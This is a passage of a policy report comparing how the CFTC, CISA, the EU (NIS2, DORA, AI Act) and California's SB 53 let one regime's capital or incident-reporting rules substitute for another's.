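The CFTC made a similar arrangement for capital, which it had left outside Groups A, B and C. A dealer's capital is roughly the shareholder money and retained profits that can absorb losses before creditors lose money. In July 2020 the CFTC adopted capital and financial reporting rules for nonbank dealers, meaning those that US bank regulators do not supervise. It allowed foreign rules to replace all or part of its own.

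On June 25, 2024, the CFTC (2024) approved determinations for certain nonbank dealers in Japan, Mexico, the European Union (France and Germany only) and the United Kingdom. A dealer must say that it intends to rely on its home rules and then wait for CFTC staff to confirm that it may.

The CFTC's *Fact Sheet and Q&A* (2024) cites a shared international standard as one reason for the approvals. The foreign capital rules and the version of the US rules the CFTC compared them with both follow the framework of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The SEC had likewise solved its problem with Canadian accounting only when both sides could use an international standard. The CFTC still required each dealer to hold at least $20 million of common equity, or its equivalent, whatever its home rules require.

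Many of these dealers had already been following home rules for years. CFTC staff had issued letters saying they would not recommend enforcement against dealers that did so while the CFTC studied the foreign regimes. The formal comparisons were slow, and the CFTC approved its final determination for Japan almost two years after proposing it in August 2022.

The foreign rule determines how much capital a dealer must hold, and the foreign supervisor is responsible for enforcing it day to day. But dealers still send their reports and notices to the United States, so the CFTC learns of trouble promptly. For an AI regulator, this is a useful middle option between full recognition and none. New York's frontier AI law has a copy requirement with a similar purpose.

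The most recent version of these conditions is in the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Capital and Financial Reporting Requirements* (2026), which covers a class of smaller French investment firms. Within 35 days of each month's end, a firm must send the CFTC and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, copies of specified financial forms that it prepares under European and French rules, translated into English and converted to dollars. It must also file several notices:

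- within 24 hours, if its regulator tells it that it has broken its capital rules;
- within 24 hours, if its regulator orders it to hold more capital or restricts its business;
- within 24 hours, if its common equity falls below $20 million;
- within 24 hours, if it fails to keep its financial records up to date;
- within 24 hours, if unpaid margin exceeds 25% of its minimum capital for one counterparty, or 50% for all of them together;
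- within two business days, if its excess capital falls by 30% or more from the last reported level.

Some of these notices give the CFTC information that the French supervisor already has. The CFTC had no information-sharing agreement with that supervisor covering such firms, so it required the firms to report any orders to raise capital or restrict their business. The notices partly substitute for cooperation between governments, but they depend on the honesty of firms that may be in difficulty.

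Other notices fill gaps in European law. The CFTC found no explicit EU duty to tell a regulator about out-of-date records, a defined fall in capital or large amounts of unpaid margin. Requesting copies of what the firm sent to Paris would not have produced these warnings. The same problem could arise with AI incidents, because a copy requirement is useful only for incidents that the foreign regime requires a developer to report.

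The margin notice also links one duty to another. To tell whether unpaid margin has exceeded the limit, a dealer needs to know how much margin the law required, and that amount may depend on the CFTC's separate rule for recognizing foreign margin requirements.

### Setting the trigger

The CFTC's experience with UK dealers illustrates how easily a retained notice can become stricter than the domestic rule from which it came. An American dealer must warn the CFTC when its capital falls below 120% of the required minimum. UK dealers face a basic requirement of 8% of their assets and other exposures, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of at least 2.5%. The CFTC proposed to apply the 120% test to the total:

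1.2 × (8% + 2.5%) = 12.6%

The dealers argued that the test should apply only to the basic 8%, which would have put the trigger at 9.6%. In its 2024 UK order, the CFTC accepted that its proposal would have been harsher than the rule for American dealers. It abandoned the 120% test and required notice of a 30% fall in excess capital. A dealer with a ratio of 20%, for example, has 12 percentage points of excess capital, so it would have to give notice if its ratio fell by 3.6 points, to 16.4%.

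The CFTC also changed when a dealer must notify it of a buffer breach. UK rules give a dealer that breaches the buffer five business days to tell its own regulator and submit a recovery plan. The CFTC first proposed to require notice within 24 hours after the dealer filed that plan, but decided to start the 24 hours at the breach instead, so American officials could learn of the problem before British ones.

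The dealers were less successful with the notice about out-of-date records. They wanted the 24 hours to start when a firm knew of the failure. The CFTC replied that a dealer should have controls to detect such failures, and left the wording unchanged. The CFTC's approach is stricter than California's for AI incidents, where the deadline runs from discovery, and it makes most sense for events a firm can monitor continuously.

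Better Markets argued that the number and variety of reporting conditions were the best evidence that the UK and US rules were not comparable. The CFTC answered that the conditions gave it the information it needed for oversight and did not undermine its conclusion about the rules as a whole. Both positions have some merit. The CFTC relied on the UK's capital rules, and it waived some American reports, including monthly data on the models that firms use to calculate risk, because the NFA already collected much of the same information. It also waived notices of large capital withdrawals, which it expected to see in the monthly accounts. But where UK law did not require a warning, the CFTC kept the American requirement as a condition of the order. It is more accurate to say that the CFTC recognized the capital rules and only part of the reporting rules.

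### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Goldman Sachs Paris applied for the French order in September 2024, and the CFTC issued it 20 months later, on May 12, 2026. The 2024 order already covered some French dealers under a similar regime, but Goldman Sachs Paris could not use it because the firm was subject to a different set of EU capital rules. When the CFTC issued the new order, the firm was the only registered dealer that met its criteria. Precise categories can therefore create more work for regulators as well as firms, since a small difference in the applicable law may require another full comparison.

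Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said in *Keynote Remarks At ISDA Annual General Meeting* (Selig, 2026) that more determinations were under way. He mentioned smaller investment firms in the EU and the UK, margin for uncleared swaps, and certain business conduct requirements, including trading agreements. Trading agreements are already in Group B, so recognizing more foreign rules on them would not change the 2020 classification. Extending recognition to the customer protections in Group C would change it, but Selig did not mention those specifically. He also suggested that the CFTC might abolish its large-trader reporting requirements, one of the duties the 2020 rule left for later.

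The CFTC may also change its own rules, against which it compares foreign ones. Katten's *If It's Broken, Please Fix It* describes a September 2025 proposal to amend the CFTC's rules on customer conduct and trading agreements, largely by making existing staff exemptions permanent. Such amendments could make some foreign rules easier to recognize, because comparability depends on what the domestic rule requires.

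A CFTC staff letter lets nonbank swap dealers in the EU and UK follow their home capital rules if the CFTC has not yet decided whether those rules are comparable. Charltons Quantum's *US CFTC Extends No-Action Relief for EU and UK Nonbank Swap Dealers* reports that this relief lasts until December 31, 2026, or until the CFTC makes that decision.

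## Incident reporting recognized on its own in cybersecurity and EU law, 2022–2026

The CFTC accepted foreign capital rules but still made dealers send their warnings of trouble to the United States. Some cybersecurity laws do nearly the opposite by excusing a company from reporting an incident to one authority if it must report to another. These overlaps are within a single legal order, between two US agencies or two EU laws. Recognition is easier there because the same legislature has authority over both sets of rules and can order the authorities to share what they receive, which it cannot order a foreign regulator to do.

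### Reports to another US agency

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Once its rules take effect, many companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health care will have to report serious cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the text in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a company must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It must also promptly report substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

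Many of these companies already report incidents to other federal agencies. The statute therefore exempts a company from all three duties if a law, regulation or contract requires it to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time.

This exception takes effect only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing reports. Without them, CISA might never learn of a pipeline attack that the operator had reported to another agency. The sharing provisions, which FindLaw reproduces, require any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, or sooner if an agreement requires it. A more recent copy of the statute, CounselStack's *Federal sharing of incident reports*, has the same 24-hour rule. The agencies must put their agreements in writing and, where practicable, publish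 them.

### How similar is similar enough?

CISA explained how it would apply the exception in its proposed rule of April 2024. It set five criteria:

- the other agency's rule must require substantially similar information;
- the report must reach CISA in a substantially similar time;
- the two agencies must have an agreement;
- they must have a mechanism that can deliver reports on time;
- the company must have submitted its report under a legal, regulatory or contractual obligation.

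The last criterion fills a gap in the statute. Read literally, the statute exempts a company that is required to report elsewhere, even if it doesn't report. A company that ignored the other agency's rule would break that rule but not CIRCIA. Under CISA's version, a company that fails to report to the other agency loses the exception and must report to CISA. The SEC dealt with the same problem by treating a breach of the Canadian rule as a breach of its own. CISA's approach is simpler in one way, because CISA never has to enforce another agency's rule, but a company may not discover that it has lost the exception until after CIRCIA's deadline has passed.

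CISA proposed to ask whether the other report's content is "functionally equivalent", meaning that it serves the same purpose and supports the same analysis, even if the forms differ. CISA declined to define the test further and kept the decision for itself, so it can accept an unfamiliar form, but its decisions are hard to predict.

The timing test is stricter, because CISA wants the report by the time the company would have had to file it directly. If another agency gives companies 36 hours, it has a further 36 hours in which to forward the report. If it gives them the full 72 hours, it must forward reports instantly. An agency that used the whole 24 hours that the statute normally allows for forwarding could therefore give companies at most 48 hours:

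72 − 24 = 48

For ransom payments, the same calculation leaves no time (24 − 24 = 0), so the agencies would need a faster arrangement, such as a shared portal. Longer deadlines make recognition easier. California's 15-day deadline for most critical safety incidents could accommodate a day's delay in forwarding, but its 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers could not.

These calculations assume that both deadlines start running at the same time. CISA gave the example of a rule that requires a report within 24 hours of *confirming* an incident. CIRCIA's 72 hours start earlier, when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A company might reasonably believe on Monday that attackers had entered its systems but take ten days to confirm it. It could then meet the 24-hour rule by reporting on the eleventh day, more than a week after CIRCIA's deadline had passed. Anyone comparing incident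 rules for AI would also have to check when each deadline starts.

The exception can also cover only part of the reporting duty. Companies must send updates "promptly", which CISA proposed to read as within 24 hours. Updates qualify for the exception only if the other agency also requires them on a similar schedule and its agreement with CISA specifically covers them. A company might therefore send its first report to one agency and its updates to CISA. This is the problem of linked duties again, since an update makes little sense to an official who has not seen the original report.

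CIRCIA also makes companies preserve data about an incident, but it imposes this duty on companies "subject to" the reporting requirements, so a company that the exception excuses from reporting could argue that it no longer has to preserve anything. CISA proposed requiring exempt companies to preserve the data anyway. This is sensible because investigators may want the data whichever agency received the report.

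### An exception nobody has used

CISA planned to list its agreements on a public website. A company could rely on the exception only if the relevant agency was listed, and would have to check that the agreement covered both the company and the type of report. CISA could reassess the other agency's rule if it changed, and could also end an agreement.

Many airlines, railroads and pipeline operators were obvious candidates for the exception because the Transportation Security Administration already makes them report cyber incidents to CISA. These companies will have two legal duties but may need to file only one report. Ports and ships are a harder case because the Coast Guard has its own reporting rule. CISA and the Coast Guard committed to exploring the exception, or another way for companies to meet both duties with one report.

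In May 2024 CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, said the agency had spoken to every federal agency with a reporting regime or a related role (Friedman, 2024, *CISA executive director Wales identifies need to work with individual agencies*). But the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, companies from several sectors asked for more alignment with other rules. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard.

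The reporting duty under CIRCIA has not started either. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent a draft to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The draft was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, which in this case means until late December. The government had not released the text when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* on October 6. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). That could mean more agreements, or only similar definitions.

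More than four years after Congress wrote the exception, it has not excused any reports. This is only weak evidence against such exceptions, since agencies have little reason to finish an agreement before they know what CIRCIA reports must contain. But it suggests that a recognition clause that depends on a separate agreement may take years to have any effect, even among agencies of one government.

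Sharing reports would be harder between countries than between US agencies. Under CIRCIA, agencies can pass reports to CISA without violating laws that would otherwise prohibit disclosure within the executive branch, and CISA must follow any stricter confidentiality rules that apply to the agency sending the report. A foreign regulator would have to promise to forward reports, and its own secrecy laws might have to change before it could. The FDA and its European counterparts needed a special commitment just to exchange unredacted inspection reports.

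The exception covers only reports to "another Federal agency", so a report to a state office or a European authority cannot qualify under the current text. Some participants in the June meetings wanted the exception to help with state rules. Fein and colleagues advise companies to prepare for duplicate reporting under several regimes, including the EU's NIS2 directive.

### Two tests in NIS2

NIS2, which the EU adopted in December 2022, covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. It requires them to manage cyber risks and to notify national authorities of significant incidents. Some must also follow cybersecurity laws for their own sector. If a sector law's requirements are at least equivalent in effect, Article 4 sets aside the relevant parts of NIS2, including those on supervision and enforcement.

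The article, as reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, has a separate test for each duty. For risk management, the sector law's measures must be at least equivalent in effect to those in NIS2. For incident notification, its requirements must be equivalent, and it must give the NIS2 authorities "immediate access" to the notifications. That access should be automatic and direct where appropriate. Because the word "or" joins the two tests, a sector law with good reporting rules but weak risk-management rules could replace NIS2's reporting rules while leaving NIS2's risk-management rules in force.

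Only the second test requires access to information, which fits the SEC's decision to recognize foreign risk controls but not foreign trade reporting.

The directive required the Commission to publish guidelines on these tests by July 17, 2023, and the Commission did so two months late. A sector law's risk management rules have to match a list of ten kinds of measure, including supply chain security, encryption and access control. Its incident rules have to match several obligations, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes guidance on NIS2 interplay with sector specific laws* explains. These start with an early warning within 24 hours, followed by fuller reports, the last of which describes the root cause. NIS2 also requires organizations to notify the recipients of their services in some cases, and the comparison has to take this into account. A law that required only one report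 after 72 hours would presumably fail, even if the report was thorough.

The guidelines list qualifying sector laws in an appendix. The European Commission (2023) added that a law missing from the appendix may still meet the tests, and that the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice. A law can therefore count before the Commission lists it, but a company relying on an unlisted law takes the risk that a court will disagree. Under CISA's proposal, a company could use the exception only if CISA had listed an agreement.

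### Banks under DORA

The guidelines give the most detail on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed cyber risk at banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. DORA passes both tests, so these companies follow it instead of NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting, and financial supervisors take over from the NIS2 authorities.

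The reporting schedules are similar, though not identical.

| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | One month after the latest fuller report |

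Under DORA, a bank that sends its first notice after 24 hours can send the fuller report 96 hours after learning of the incident, a day later than NIS2 would allow, but it may have to send the first notice much sooner than under NIS2. Equivalence in effect evidently allows such differences, whereas a requirement that every stage be at least as fast would have ruled out DORA.

EU legislators had in effect deemed DORA equivalent already, and the Commission's guidelines explained why, so DORA does not prove that an independent assessor can apply the two tests. The legislators negotiated DORA and NIS2 at the same time and adopted them on the same day. DORA itself provides that it counts as a sector law under Article 4, and the preamble to NIS2 confirms this. The Commission also issued its guidelines before the EU had settled DORA's detailed deadlines.

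DORA requires financial supervisors to pass details of major incidents to the NIS2 authorities, and it lets member states require financial companies to send their reports to those authorities as well. A national cybersecurity agency can therefore learn that the same attackers have struck a bank and a hospital, even though the two report under different laws.

The separate tests and the rule that only incident reporting requires access would work equally well between countries. Transferring supervision is less likely to work. NIS2 authorities can leave banks to financial supervisors because both apply EU law and answer ultimately to the same court. The CFTC and the SEC kept their powers over foreign dealers even when they accepted foreign rules, and a state that recognized foreign AI rules would probably want to do the same.

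Legislators can make later comparisons easier by using the same terms from the start. Under a recital of NIS2, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, drafters of future sector laws should take account of the directive's definitions and supervisory system. Recitals are not binding, but shared definitions would remove one of the more tedious parts of the comparison.

### What banks keep under the AI Act

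The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its most detailed requirements to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Most of these requirements fall on the system's provider, and a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system counts as the provider.

Article 17 requires each provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures with thirteen parts. They cover matters such as design, testing, data management and record-keeping. EU financial law already requires banks and insurers to have internal governance arrangements. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that complies with those rules has met most of the duty, but it must still follow the AI Act on three of the thirteen parts:

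- the system for managing the risks of the AI system;
- monitoring of the AI system after it goes on the market;
- procedures for reporting serious incidents.

This is a form of deemed compliance. The retained parts are those where a bank's ordinary governance is least likely to help. A bank may have excellent controls over lending but no procedure for detecting that its scoring system discriminates against women, or for deciding whether to report it.

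Article 17(4) also shows that a legislature can recognize outside rules on governance without recognizing those on incident procedures. California's clause on federal rules does the opposite, recognizing them for incident reporting but not for framework publication. Which duty to recognize first therefore depends on whether the outside rules address the risk in question, not on the type of duty.

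### Fewer incidents to report

Article 73(9) concerns the reports themselves. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
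- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems must normally report all four to the authorities. Article 73(9) narrows this duty for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting obligations on these providers, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

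The line here divides incident reporting, which the other laws mostly treat as a single category. A plausible reason is that laws on cybersecurity and product safety often require reports of injuries or disruption but seldom of discrimination. The division also explains why a bank needs its own AI incident procedures under Article 17(4). Even with the narrower duty, it must be able to recognize and report a breach of fundamental rights.

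The clause is much less detailed than Article 4 of NIS2. It does not explain what makes reporting obligations "equivalent", leaving that to Commission guidance and, eventually, the courts. It also sets no condition that the AI authority receive the reports providers file under the other law.

Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rates an applicant as a very high risk and quotes a price the applicant can't afford. The applicant goes without health insurance, delays treatment and dies. The death could be a serious incident under the AI Act, which includes indirect harm. DORA probably would not require a report, because it deals with events that compromise computer systems, and the insurer's were working normally. If regulators treated DORA as equivalent for every purpose, the insurer might not have to report the death to anyone. Regulators could avoid this gap by narrowing the AI duty only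 for the kinds of incident that the other law covers.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have eased Article 17 for some smaller companies but left Articles 17(4) and 73(9) unchanged. The amendment mainly delays these two clauses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new starting dates for high-risk duties as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and August 2, 2028, so nobody has practical experience with either clause yet. Both clauses concern high-risk systems, and the Act's separate incident duty for the most capable general-purpose models has no equivalent of Article 73(9).

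### One filing, several recipients

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a way to reduce duplicate reporting that does not rely on recognition. Companies would file incident reports through a single online entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which would route each report to the authorities entitled to receive it. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the directive on the resilience of critical entities, and the regulation on electronic identification, but not reports under the AI Act.

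If ransomware attackers shut down a hospital's operating rooms and copy patients' records, the hospital may have to notify one authority under NIS2 and another under the GDPR. Under a recognition clause, a report to the first authority might excuse the hospital from reporting to the second. With a single entry point, the hospital would still owe both reports but could submit them together.

Nobody would have to decide whether the laws were equivalent, and no authority would lose information. These are considerable advantages, given how long CISA has spent on equivalence and how much of Article 4 is about preserving authorities' access to information. The hospital's lawyers would save less time than its clerks, because they would still have to check each law's definition of an incident, and the hospital would still have to meet the earliest deadline. At the same time, the Commission proposed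 relaxing one of the laws, the GDPR, by extending its deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting notifications to breaches likely to put people at high risk.

A central portal is also an attractive target for attackers. Fein and colleagues report that participants in CISA's June meetings warned about collecting sensitive details of many companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses in one place. The warning concerned CISA's own reports, but it applies at least as strongly to a system that handles reports under five laws. If AI developers reported through such a portal, it might hold descriptions of how someone had stolen a model or evaded its safeguards.

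The entry point is in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act, and the bill needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Companies would have to use the entry point starting 18 months after the law entered into force, or 24 months if the Commission found that it was not ready. Even if legislators had adopted the bill on the day the Commission proposed it, companies would not have had to use the entry point before May 2027.

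Countries could build something similar without a common legislature, though they would have to agree on who ran it and who could read the reports. A more modest step is to agree on a common reporting format. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published one for cyber and other operational incidents, which authorities can adopt in whole or in part. A company can then reuse most of its report to one authority when reporting to another, while each authority keeps its own deadline and definition of an incident.

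## A proposal to recognize whole regimes and California's narrower answer, 2025

CISA and the European Commission expect a detailed comparison before one incident-reporting rule substitutes for another. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to recognize other regimes without such a comparison.

The request came in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated August 11, while SB 53 was before the State Assembly. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, urged the state to consider a frontier developer compliant with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

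- signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they are complying with the AI Act;
- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for capabilities that matter to national security.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and that it had committed to evaluations with CAISI. OpenAI was therefore close to qualifying by both routes.

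### A signature in place of every duty

Under this proposal, a developer's signature alone would have covered every duty. The developer would not have had to show that it was following the Code, and no state official would have had to decide whether the Code resembled California's rules. For example, a developer that agreed to let CAISI test its models for knowledge of biological weapons could have escaped the duty to tell California about the theft of a model.

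At one point in the letter, Lehane recommends "integrating the provisions" of the Code into a compliance pathway, which could be read as a milder proposal to hold developers to those provisions. But the request itself mentions only signing, and OpenAI (2025) repeated it in the same terms in a post the next day.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack essay by nomadsvagabonds and one of the longer responses, distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts paperwork but leaves each authority able to enforce its own rules. Under substitution, compliance with one framework automatically counts as compliance with another. Nomadsvagabonds argues that OpenAI was asking for substitution and calling it harmonization.

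The distinction is too sharp, because the SEC lets Canadian disclosure rules substitute for its own and can still penalize a company that breaks them. The essay's better argument is that the EU can still enforce the AI Act if a signatory ignores the Code, whereas California would have given up its own law in exchange for a voluntary commitment and would have had nothing to enforce if a company broke it. The essay adds that the Code makes public disclosure largely optional, while SB 53 requires it, and that CAISI's tests may involve classified information and need not be public.

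There is also a geographic gap. A developer could sign the Code and then release a model in California but not in Europe, and European officials would have little reason to examine that model.

Lehane's strongest argument concerned expertise. Some safety tests need access to sensitive information and national security specialists, which federal agencies have and a state does not. Agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so a state that rewarded them might persuade more developers to submit to testing. The Substack essay agrees that California should not run its own tests on classified biological threats. But SB 53 required developers to publish their policies and report their accidents, both of which a state office can read, and never required the state to test models. When Lehane wrote in August, the bill still required independent audits starting in 2030, so his argument had more force then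 than a month later, after legislators had removed them.

OpenAI also objected to duplicated work, which is a real burden. The Code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering, and a company that has written one safety framework gains little by writing a second in a different format. That is a good reason to accept a document written for the EU if its contents are adequate, but not to excuse a company that has only promised to write one.

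### What the state office can designate

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The law contains a far narrower recognition clause, in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13.

Under subdivision (h), the Office of Emergency Services can adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A federal rule on data breaches might have a much shorter deadline than California's and still fail the requirement about purpose, because it is meant to protect personal information.

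The first condition is hard to apply because the statute does not say how to weigh a shorter deadline against a narrower definition of an incident. Suppose a federal rule required reports within 72 hours, but only of incidents that had killed someone. Its deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days, but it would not cover a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone, which California counts as a critical safety incident in some circumstances. The office might accept the federal rule if it judged the rule as a whole, as the CFTC does with its groups of duties, but it would not if it checked each kind of incident separately.

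The inclusion of guidance documents is surprising, since they usually bind nobody. The SEC accepts compliance with a German rule only if the rule legally binds the dealer. California can be less strict because, under subdivision (i), a developer that chooses a designated document and then departs from it breaks state law, so voluntary federal guidance would become binding on any developer that opted in.

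In its largest concession, subdivision (h) also states that the federal rule need not require any report to California. NIS2 requires immediate access to reports filed under another law, CIRCIA allows its exception only if there is an agreement to share them, and New York's later version of the clause requires copies. California's statute lets the state's own office and the Attorney General send incident reports to the federal government, but it has no provision for the federal government to send reports to California.

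The state could therefore miss incidents that it passed the law to learn about. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and it cannot review a report that went only to the federal government. Members of the public can still report incidents to the office directly, but it might then know less about an incident than federal officials do. The statute does not require the office to designate any federal rule, so it could avoid this problem by waiting to designate one until the responsible agency agreed to share reports. However, the statute does not require the office to ask for copies.

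Confidentiality would change too, because California's public records exemption covers incident reports only if they go to the state office. Federal law would determine whether the public could obtain a report filed with a federal agency.

### What a developer takes on by opting in

Even after a federal standard is designated, a developer that wants to use it must first declare its intent to the Office of Emergency Services under subdivision (i). The developer is then "deemed in compliance with this section" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* correctly describes the office as able to defer to federal requirements, but each developer must also choose to use the federal standard, so two companies could report the same kind of incident to different governments.

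The clause settles the question that the Arden and Belmar example left open by taking the SEC's approach. A developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. If the federal standard allowed 72 hours and the developer reported on day five, it would be in breach even though California's ordinary deadline was still ten days away. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, calls the clause a "safe harbor". Opting in lets a developer prepare a single set of reports, but a developer that chooses a stricter federal standard can end up more exposed under state law than one that stays with California's own rule.

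A developer can return to the state rule by declaring that it revokes its choice. The statute sets no notice period and no limit on switching. A developer that missed a 72-hour deadline could revoke its choice on day four and file with the state before day 15. That would probably not erase the earlier violation, though the statute doesn't address this.

A developer that meets the federal standard complies with "this section", but one that falls short violates "this chapter", which is the state's entire frontier AI act. The broader term matters because the act's whistleblower protections cover certain safety employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company has violated the chapter. State law would therefore protect such an employee for revealing that the company had concealed an incident from a federal agency.

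The penalty section lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that had trained a frontier model would have to file the same reports and could opt into the same federal standard, but it would not face that penalty for missing its deadline.

Under subdivision (j), the office may designate a federal standard but must revoke the designation if the standard no longer meets the conditions, for instance because a federal agency has doubled its deadline. There is no timetable for revocation, and the office has no duty to review designations regularly. Until it acts, developers that follow the loosened federal rule remain in compliance. Repeal of the federal standard would be even more awkward, because a developer might have opted into a standard that no longer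 required anything.

### Why "this section" matters

The duty to report incidents is in section 22757.13, and the duty to publish a framework is in section 22757.12. Because the deemed-compliance provision covers only "this section", a federal standard can replace only the duties in the section where that provision appears.

| Duty | Location | Can a designated federal standard replace it? |
|---|---|---|
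| Publish, follow and review a framework | 22757.12(a)–(b) | No |
| Publish a transparency report at each release | 22757.12(c) | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 22757.12(d) | No |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 22757.12(e) | No |
| Keep unredacted versions of published documents | 22757.12(f) | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | 22757.13(c)(1) | Yes |
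| Warn an appropriate authority of imminent danger | 22757.13(c)(2) | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Labor Code 1107.1 | No |

The last "yes" needs care because California's emergency warning may go to a local police force, while a federal standard might send it to an agency in Washington. If the office designated that standard without considering who received the warning, the people best placed to respond could be the last to hear, unless another law required the developer to tell them.

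A developer that opted into a federal incident standard would still have to send California its internal-risk summaries, because that duty is in the framework section. It would send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule it had set.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had launched a new coding model without following its own safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). If true, that would violate section 22757.12, and OpenAI could not excuse it by meeting a federal incident standard. Under the company's August 2025 proposal, signing the EU Code would have counted as compliance with state law.

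The framework section still affects incident reporting. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a large developer must do what its framework describes. If the framework promised a report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, a developer switching to a federal standard would have to amend it and, if the change was material, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Otherwise, its report could comply with the reporting section but violate the framework section.

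### Federal rules only

The clause covers only federal documents, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot designate the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice, however closely their incident rules match California's, or the laws of New York or Illinois. A developer that reports an incident to the EU or New York must still report it to California.

Foreign rules have some influence elsewhere in the act. A developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates international standards. The California Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the act's definitions. A developer could base much of its framework on the EU Code, but it would still have to publish that framework under California law.

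SB 53 therefore dropped half of OpenAI's request and kept the federal half in a much reduced form. An agreement between CAISI and one company is probably not a "law, regulation, or guidance document", so the office could not designate it. Such an agreement might still matter, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal entity. If a testing agreement forbade a developer to reveal certain results, the developer might be able to leave them out of its transparency report, but its other duties would remain.

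### How the clause entered the bill

The clause on recognizing federal rules was added to the bill late. On July 16, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzed a version that sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Its account of the bill's provisions and of the committee's main amendments describes no power to recognize federal rules. The only federal rules it mentions in connection with the bill's scope are thresholds that the Attorney General was to consider when redefining a "large developer".

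PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists three further Assembly versions, dated July 17, September 2 and September 5. By September 11, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again, it included the recognition clause. The September 5 amendments most likely added the clause, because it depends on the Office of Emergency Services and, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), those amendments introduced reporting to that office.

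The committee thought the clause might "lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". That suggests an aim beyond sparing companies paperwork, because a federal agency that wanted developers to use its rule in California would have a reason to make it at least as strict as the state's. The clause seems to have received little other attention. The Senate analysis omits it from its list of what the bill does, and so does the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's floor vote. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8.

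*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) is the best evidence of its purpose. Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, the state would need to align its rules so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". The bill met this need "by authorizing a compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements". Newsom encouraged legislators to watch federal developments beyond incident reporting and ensure alignment while keeping SB 53's "high bar". Recognizing federal rules on frameworks would therefore require another act of the Legislature.

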